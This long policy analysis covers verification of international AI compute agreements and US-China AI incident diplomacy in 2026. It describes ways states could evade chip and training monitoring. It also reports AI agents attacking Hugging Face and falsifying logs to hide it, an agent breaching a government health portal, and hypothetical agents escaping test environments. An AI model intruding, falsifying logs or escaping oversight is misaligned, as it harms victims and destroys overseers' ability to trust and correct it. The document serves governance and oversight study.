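The radar near Krasnoyarsk was too big to hide from satellites. Researchers who design checks for AI agreements look for something equally hard to hide, and most focus on the specialised chips that train and run frontier models. Inspectors would probably spend much of their time counting hardware even if an agreement limited what a model may do.

### Why inspectors would count chips

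A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy without changing the original. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. The code for a new training method is even smaller, but training a frontier model takes many chips.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a chip of that speed spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a developer would need about 145,000 of them to finish a run at the limit in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces.

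The chips also come from very few places. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against relying on monitoring data centres, even though they are easier to see than chips. A state could spread one training run over twenty buildings with 5,000 chips each, and a government could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Each building would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, while some 500 data centres around the world already have room for more than 10 MW. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and a rule that opened every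 large one would also send foreign inspectors into buildings that run a government's classified networks. Scher and Thiergart still support watching for new data centres, but as a supplement to tracking the chips.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks nobody could govern it without controlling all computing infrastructure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller's argument is not very convincing while frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but it would become convincing if a few hundred were enough.

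### Declaring, tracing and counting

Each state would first declare its AI chips, their owners and their locations in a register, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up in less than a year. The obvious way to cheat is to leave chips out, and nobody has a complete list to check the register against. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further work, several times as many as the example requires.

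Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave no proper sales records. Barnett also expects some governments would stockpile chips before a ban took effect, and some would refuse to declare the chips in their military data centres. Even an honest government would then have trouble proving that it had no undeclared chips.

New chips are easier to track. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, and every company that handled it would document the transfer until it reached a registered data centre. A state could cheat by diverting chips on the way or by building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Ansari rates a full register of chips as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

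A chip could also help prove its location. A server at a known location would send it a question, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. To cheat, a state would have to extract the key and put it in another device at the declared location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would cover the whole world and cost less than a million dollars over several years. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to take two to four years, mainly because existing chips may not protect their keys well enough against a major intelligence service.

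Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register. This works well for detecting large diversions, but not small ones. If 5,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors checking a sample of 100 would discover the gap more than 99% of the time. If only 100 were missing, they would miss it about nine times out of ten. A state could also borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit, so Scher and Thiergart want cameras inside and joint monitoring of the gates, which has a precedent in the nuclear START treaty. All this is possible with existing equipment, but it is politically difficult because a government has to let the inspectors in.

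### Confirming what a cluster computed

Once inspectors have counted the chips, they still need to know what the chips are being used for. Running a finished model for its users (*inference*) takes much the same hardware as training a new one. A government that accepts a limit on training will want to keep earning money from inference, so inspectors have to tell the two apart.

The most thorough method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals during training and records the data used between them. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and checks that it produces the next saved copy. Because the saved copies contain the model, this would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak. Nobody knows yet what it would take to build such a data centre, since each side would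 suspect the other, or a supplier, of planting a back door in the hardware.

A developer might also declare a real but harmless job and do the forbidden work in the time left over. The verifier therefore has to account for all the available chip time. In the example, 145,000 chips provide 14.5 million chip-days. If the developer can explain only 13 million of them, the remaining 1.5 million would be enough for about a tenth of the forbidden run.

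Measuring power use and network traffic from outside is less intrusive. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy, but only on systems whose users weren't trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could make training look like inference by running it 20% slower. They suggest that an inspector read the code once, while measuring the power use of a permitted job, and afterwards check only that the power pattern stays the same. They think this could be ready in under two years.

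They also see promise in restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a chip that answers questions in text sends out very little. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but would be of little use for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the restriction would hinder permitted work with images and video, and it may stop working if training comes to need less communication between chips. Ansari cites research on training with a hundredth of the usual amount.

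The most complete record would come from the chips themselves. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers added the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A more secure design would put a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case that disables the chip if somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop this and fit it to existing chips in one to three years. Ansari cites an estimate that protection built into the chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and then four more years to reach enough chips.

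A government with its own chip laboratory could probably defeat a sealed case, but Ansari argues that it could hardly do so thousands of times. A back door planted at the factory would be worse because it could affect every chip made there. Ansari would therefore settle for cases that reveal tampering, much as the IAEA looks for evidence of interference with nuclear material. Progress in AI may make even that hard. Scher and Thiergart note that the strongest attacker in a widely used security standard is about a thousand people with a billion dollars, but a future state might have 100,000 AI systems as capable as human experts.

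*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent "layers" of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat them all. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one tapping the network and the other measuring things like power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch seven out of eight violations.

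Only the human layers are available now. Baker and colleagues warn that the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari also found, in a survey of 20 hardware methods, that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. But the success of the human layers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A training run on 145,000 chips involves many engineers, suppliers and electricians, any of whom might talk. A state could more easily staff a small run with a few dozen people it trusts.

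If none of these methods satisfied the other side, a state could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would work today, but the owner would lose all income from the chips, including income from permitted uses.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten regard hidden chips as the weakest point of any agreement, because a verifier who can't find them can check only what each state chooses to show. Cooling is the best physical clue. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, which requires rows of cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

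In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 H100s, though they concede that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence services may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

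Electricity records are of limited help. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating state would be unlikely to allow.

The forbidden run in the example, at 145,000 chips and 200 MW, would be very hard to hide in one place. If it were divided among 29 sites, each would need only 5,000 chips and about 7 MW. Google has trained models across several data centres, and smaller groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one of those runs, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. But the largest of these internet-trained models had about 10 billion parameters, and Ansari reports that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.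 Twenty-nine secret sites would also need 29 sets of builders and technicians, which would create more chances for a leak.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computation needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, two years later a developer could match the example's result with a ninth of the computation, or about 16,000 chips. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows what these rates would mean for the example, with a tenfold rate added for comparison.

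| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 48,000 chips, 68 MW | 16,000 chips, 23 MW | 5,400 chips, 7.5 MW |
| 10 times | 14,500 chips, 20 MW | 1,450 chips, 2 MW | 145 chips, 0.2 MW |
| 60 times | 2,400 chips, 3.4 MW | 40 chips, 0.06 MW | 1 chip |

The highest rate is unlikely to last, since it would let a single chip reproduce a frontier training run within three years. But even the lowest rate would bring the site below 10 MW in the third year. A cheat could get below 10 MW sooner by using fewer chips for longer. The second year's run, which takes 100 days on 16,000 chips, would take about 320 days on 5,000. Because the estimates vary so widely, negotiators can't tell whether satellites would be useful for three years or for less than one.

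How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Better algorithms also help those with the most chips, so the largest clusters may continue to produce the most capable models. If governments only want to keep anyone from moving far beyond the current frontier, Scher and Thiergart think watching the largest users of compute may be enough. To prevent a particular capability, such as expert help with bioweapons, governments would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as the compute needed to train a model with that capability falls.

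Finding every relevant data centre would be a very large task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and one draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Tracking individual chips is more reliable than looking for buildings, because a registered chip stays on the register however small its site.

Governments could also try to slow the progress itself by restricting research. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors would track the leading researchers and interview them about their work, which is conceivable because few people can advance the frontier. But a state could cheat by running a classified programme, and monitoring researchers would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

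### A data centre under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail the suggestion that computers could be hidden on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander now runs underwater data centres commercially. But Microsoft's capsule drew only 0.24 MW. Teague and colleagues calculate that a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW. This would require 75 to 100 capsules, each several times as powerful as Microsoft's, spread over about two to nine hectares of seabed.

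Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry much larger loads and the water would carry away the heat. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning dust off a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but that would be very expensive and cause long delays.

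Once the site was running, it would be hard to find. In open coastal water, currents would spread the heat, and the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the hum of the electrical equipment, probably inside the state's territorial waters. Ships' generators and wind farms hum at the same frequency, so somebody would still have to examine the seabed with sonar.

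A verifier would have a much better chance during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay heavy power cables. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Tracking the ships would not help if the state had laid the cable before the agreement began, although later repairs might still attract attention.

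Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely hiding place, but their reason is not very reassuring. They think a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where trucks and technicians can come and go. Their conclusion also depends on the size of the run. After two years of threefold gains in efficiency, the example run would need only about as many chips as Meta used. Faults would then occur every three hours instead of every half hour, which would make them much easier to work around.

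### How governments could lose the ability to enforce limits

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they one day decided to. The system he wants to keep possible is based on a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, written by his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He identifies fifteen developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could undo each.

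| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued gains in algorithms; new kinds of AI, or better results from running models for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can survive and spread without people |
| Difficult | AI chips in too many hands to find; chip factories in too many places to watch; training across scattered sites; the failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more AI powers or a war between the United States and China |
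| Reversible | Successful tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; a lack of credible penalties |

The most important thing to check for is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett uses the term for any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, help build another that could, or do either after modification. Such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large clusters until such a model exists, but afterwards they would have to watch every cluster that could run it.

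Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the developer could keep any of them. If the model could also spread by itself, even extreme measures might fail. RAND has examined shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

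To keep the option of a halt open, Barnett wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip-making concentrated, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. He also recommends that governments tell each other where their main AI data centres are. Most of these steps would be useful even without a halt, because rules on how developers train AI need the same monitoring.

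Kissinger admits that nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, and takes this as a reason to act early. It is a fair reason for modest precautions but a weaker one for burdensome or intrusive measures, because a government that can't recognise the point can't tell whether it is acting years too soon or already too late.

His case is stronger because better hardware takes time to develop. By the estimate Ansari cites, chips with built-in monitoring would be common only after five and a half to eight years. By then, even with the slowest gain in efficiency, the forbidden run in the example would need fewer than 350 chips. Someone could avoid the monitoring by doing the run on old chips that lack it.

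### What chip counts cannot show

A perfect count of chips and their working hours would show how much computing a state had done, but not what it was for. Two training runs of the same size could produce a model that designs medicines and one that breaks into power grids. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule against specialised military models could limit the training data, for example by excluding data about weapons. To enforce such a rule, the verifier would have to examine the data, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Baker and colleagues also concede that small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks, and their proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

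An army can also adopt a model that its developer trained for civilians. The training would look normal, and the army could then adapt the model to its own purposes. According to research that Ansari reviews, such *fine-tuning* typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, which makes it too widespread to track. The adapted model could run on a few chips inside a military base.

A state or group that steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, has no large training run to declare. Counting chips can limit who makes frontier models, but it reveals little about who has them. The remedy for theft is better security at the company that trained the model, but a developer cannot take back copies of an open-weight model.

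Developers can also transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, a technique called *distillation*. Ansari describes how a company could train a model above the legal threshold without ever releasing it, then use it to train a smaller model below the threshold and sell that one. A check on all training would still catch the large run, but a check on only the products a company sells would miss it.

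Running a model for longer on each question can also improve its answers without further training. A limit on training does not prevent this, so governments might have to monitor inference as well.

Finally, compute is an uncertain guide to danger, so governments may prefer a rule that every frontier model must pass certain safety tests, whatever its size. The verifier would then have to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Secure hardware could compare the two without revealing either, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. They also think the science of testing is too immature to establish many of the properties governments care about. A model may therefore be unsafe even if its test result is perfectly verified.

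### How much checking an agreement needs

Governments could open an incident channel without declaring any chips. A state loses little if the other side uses the channel badly. The main way to cheat is to fail to report an accident, and the victims may notice it anyway, as Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents. A government can check any warning it receives against data from its own networks.

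A promise to announce large new data centres would need only a little more checking. Satellites can already find most sites above 10 MW, and an unannounced site would give the other government a reason to ask questions. Both governments would also get practice in comparing declarations with what they can see.

A limit on training needs all the steps described above, because a state could use a gap in any one of them to get around the others. Inspectors could check every declared site carefully and still miss 100,000 chips held elsewhere, and even a complete register of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The checks must also be better when a state has more to gain from a violation, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart want checks that make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times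 as long.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if those were needed very soon, because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. A state could let inspectors read its code, watch its data centres and question its engineers, but these checks are also the most likely to expose its secrets. If governments wait for monitoring devices that reveal less, they may find a limit easier to accept, but by then they will probably have to find many more chips and detect much smaller training runs.

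## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither step requires inspectors or counting chips. Their presidents had also declared that humans should keep control of nuclear launches and, according to the American side, be involved in other major military decisions. Reaching these agreements took three years and two American administrations, and the two governments often described the same agreement differently.

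### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, a few weeks after Kissinger and Allison urged them to talk about AI. They agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times describes these as the first high-level US-China talks on AI's dangers, and says that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line.

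The officials who met in Geneva in May 2024 did not get close to setting one up. Four people who attended, apparently on the American side, told the newspaper that a large US delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold China back. Both governments publicly called the exchange constructive, but the White House added that it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions.

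Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also says they were less interested than the Americans in building AI that could match people at everything. Chinese policy was to spread AI through factories and services, so loss of control seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so uninterested. He thinks China understood the risks well enough and was behind because it lacked computing power. On either account, Chinese officials had little reason to accept limits that they saw as mainly a way to make an American project safer or keep a Chinese one small.

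In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, so it is better documented than anything the two countries have since said about military AI. A state could use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and even recommend a launch without breaking the commitment, as long as a person made the decision. The commitment is therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times suggests when it describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither side can check what happens in the other's command posts. Sullivan valued the statement mainly as a precedent, calling it "a breaking of the seal".

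### Why Washington returned to the subject

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws Ferguson compares to the atomic bomb. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a report by the news agency AFP published on TAG24, says Anthropic kept the model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. People in government and industry saw it as a new kind of cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, alarm about Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel, officials told the Los Angeles Times.

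Washington was worried about what a model like Mythos could do, while people in China also feared falling further behind. Remler says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", because they lacked the computing power to match it. In Washington the change of mind came from the White House and was not yet widespread. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

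OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to resume talks, but the attack may help explain why the talks came to focus on accidents. In May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke mostly of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. By November he wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). White House officials were considering some kind of emergency channel before July, so the attack probably strengthened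 an existing idea.

A Chinese column, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), offers another explanation. It retells a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An intelligence analyst with US special forces had used a chatbot to study the ship, and the resulting report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The column points out that American and Chinese negotiators met two days after CNN published the story. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the governments had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and the column itself says neither has connected the two events. If the story is accurate, though, it shows how an AI error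 could cause a clash without any system escaping its developer's control.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

After the Beijing summit in May, the two governments announced somewhat different things. China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" to help AI serve human progress. Bessent, for the United States, spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. The Chinese description could cover almost anything. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two sides might even share their experience of youth employment, and that they might get on better if they discussed chip exports elsewhere. Bessent's version had a clearer purpose, but could have been used to justify restricting the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish.

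Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York on 20 September, as part of their trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Geneva meeting, held under Biden, was outside that mechanism. The new arrangement resembles Bill Bishop's plan, which also put the treasury secretary and a vice premier in charge. Senior negotiators who already meet regularly now handle AI, but a quarrel over tariffs could more easily interrupt the talks.

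Xi visited Washington later that week. Both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The second commitment would be more useful in a case like that of the cargo ship, where the danger came from soldiers acting on a bad report. The presidents also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.

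The two governments use different terms for the subject of the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI. The Chinese wording in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still refers to artificial intelligence. The White House uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including systems that exist today, so the dialogue is not limited to future machines cleverer than people. The difference might still cause trouble when officials draft rules, because a "super intelligence incident" sounds like a failure of a very advanced model, while an "AI incident" could also involve a simple program that runs a railway signal.

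At the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, but Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's language is a notable change from Geneva, where his officials had treated loss of control as a theoretical concern. But it commits China to very little, since no government claims to oppose human control of AI.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to have a direct line for serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Exchanging testing methods went beyond what the governments had announced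 in September. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

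The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about war, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule would cover even a system that decides which drone photographs an analyst should see, while the second would let a machine choose every target once a commander had approved the operation.

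VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Xi may therefore have made a general remark that Bessent heard as a military promise, or he may have agreed and preferred not to publish it. An unwritten understanding between presidents can still matter, but officers in either army would have trouble obeying it without a written rule.

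Even a written version would need definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough, and have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The new understanding covers many more weapons than the Lima statement but sets a weaker requirement, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example if they have only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

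Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, thinks the real danger is time pressure. He says China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents. Unless governments say clearly which decisions people must make, commanders in a war could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He also complains that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Such scenarios would give American and Chinese officers something specific to discuss, and the officers could write them without describing their own systems.

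At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore establish "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He didn't say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The promise was surprising because he had told the summit in Shenzhen days earlier that he opposed global rules on AI. He was also under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, thinks that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump's statement at the press conference that "whoever wins SI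 wins" fits that view.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published after the summit, said both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was probably not meant to be the November round, since on 24 November Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The officials may have met without saying so, or postponed the meeting until closer to the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year.

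### How a warning would travel

Nobody has published a procedure for the incident channel, but it would need four basic steps. A company tells its government about an incident, officials decide whether it is serious enough to pass on, an office sends the warning, and the other government responds. One way to test these steps is to suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face.

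The US government can't warn China about a serious AI incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report such incidents. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has suggested that his state could act before the federal government, which may be slow. He was speaking to Yuyuan Tantan, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, in an interview reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. California could probably make companies based there report to it, but the Chinese government would still need to hear from the US federal government.

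A duty to report also has to specify when the deadline starts to run. In the real case, the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Even if the law had required a report within an hour of discovery, the American government would have learned this a week after the attack. The Chinese company would have noticed the intrusion first, so the channel must carry questions as well as warnings. In this example, Beijing would describe the intrusion to Washington and ask whether an American system was behind it. Washington would then need the authority to make American companies search their records quickly.

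Next, officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to the other country. Triolo thinks that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Their suggestions lead to different results for some plausible incidents:

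| Incident | Triolo's trigger: unauthorised access | Chan's focus: serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a company in the other country but do little damage | Report | Don't report |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in the other country | Report | Report |
| An AI system that manages a country's own power grid fails and causes a long blackout | Don't report | Report |
| An agent escapes from its test environment, but its developer stops it before it leaves the company's network | Don't report | Don't report |

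The attack on Hugging Face resembles the case in the first row, since Amodei considers the economic damage minimal. A rule based on harm alone might therefore miss the event that made many people want a channel. Under a rule based on access, an office would report every break-in, and if AI agents break into foreign websites every day, its counterpart will soon start to ignore the messages.

A government would be more reluctant to tell a rival about the failure in the last row, because nobody outside the company has suffered and the rival might learn something about American models. But engineers can learn from near misses like this what goes wrong before it causes a disaster. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research among the incidents the governments might discuss. Officials could perhaps leave near misses out of urgent warnings and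 describe them in general terms at the regular dialogue.

Sisson's other category is deliberate attacks using AI. The channel should work reasonably well when the attackers are criminals, because both governments would like to catch them, but it can't work when the attacker is one of the governments, because that government is unlikely to announce its own operation. Worse, a government that has carried out an attack could use the channel to claim falsely that an AI system had acted by itself. The other government would need evidence, such as the company's logs, before believing this, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can falsify logs.

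According to the Huxiu column, the governments also have not settled who determines that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China doesn't want one side to set the threshold alone. If each government applies its own threshold, either can stay silent and claim that the incident was minor. Agreeing on a shared threshold in advance would take longer, but it would give each side grounds for complaint when the other says nothing.

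Triolo expects each country to need technical staff to send warnings that pass the threshold, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. These staff are not identified in the public statements. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury is not an obvious place to analyse a rogue agent. Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so at least one office would have to work at night. Sisson adds that a warning about nuclear command systems or similarly vital infrastructure should quickly reach both presidents, so the technical office would also need a way to bypass several layers of officials.

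The sender then has to decide how much to disclose. For the imagined attack on a Chinese company, a useful first message would give the time of the attack, the networks the agents came from, what they were trying to reach and whether OpenAI had stopped them. Chinese engineers might also ask which security flaw the agents had used, so they could look for other intrusions. But American officials might want to keep that flaw secret so their own spies could use it. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

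The last step is the least clear. EconoTimes notes that the public statements do not cover what happens after an alert. At a minimum, the other government should confirm receipt. It could also block traffic from the affected networks, ask for more information, or promise not to treat the incident as an attack while the two sides investigate. That promise would be the most valuable response because it would keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it is also the hardest to give while computers are still failing.

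A call may go unanswered. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chinese leaders may see silence as a way to show displeasure, which would be dangerous if the call concerned an AI agent still spreading through Chinese networks. Talks between technical offices would probably suffer less from this than calls between ministers, especially if the staff had already dealt with each other over minor incidents. Regular test messages, like those Cold War hotline operators exchanged, would at least show whether the line worked and whether anyone was reading.

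### Shared terms and levels of response

Several of these difficulties arise because the governments have no common way to describe how serious an incident is. The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong has proposed that they agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. Yuyuan Tantan suggested a similar agenda for November. The two sides would first decide what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Yuyuan Tantan's source close to the Chinese negotiators said there had been too little time to deal with such specifics in September.

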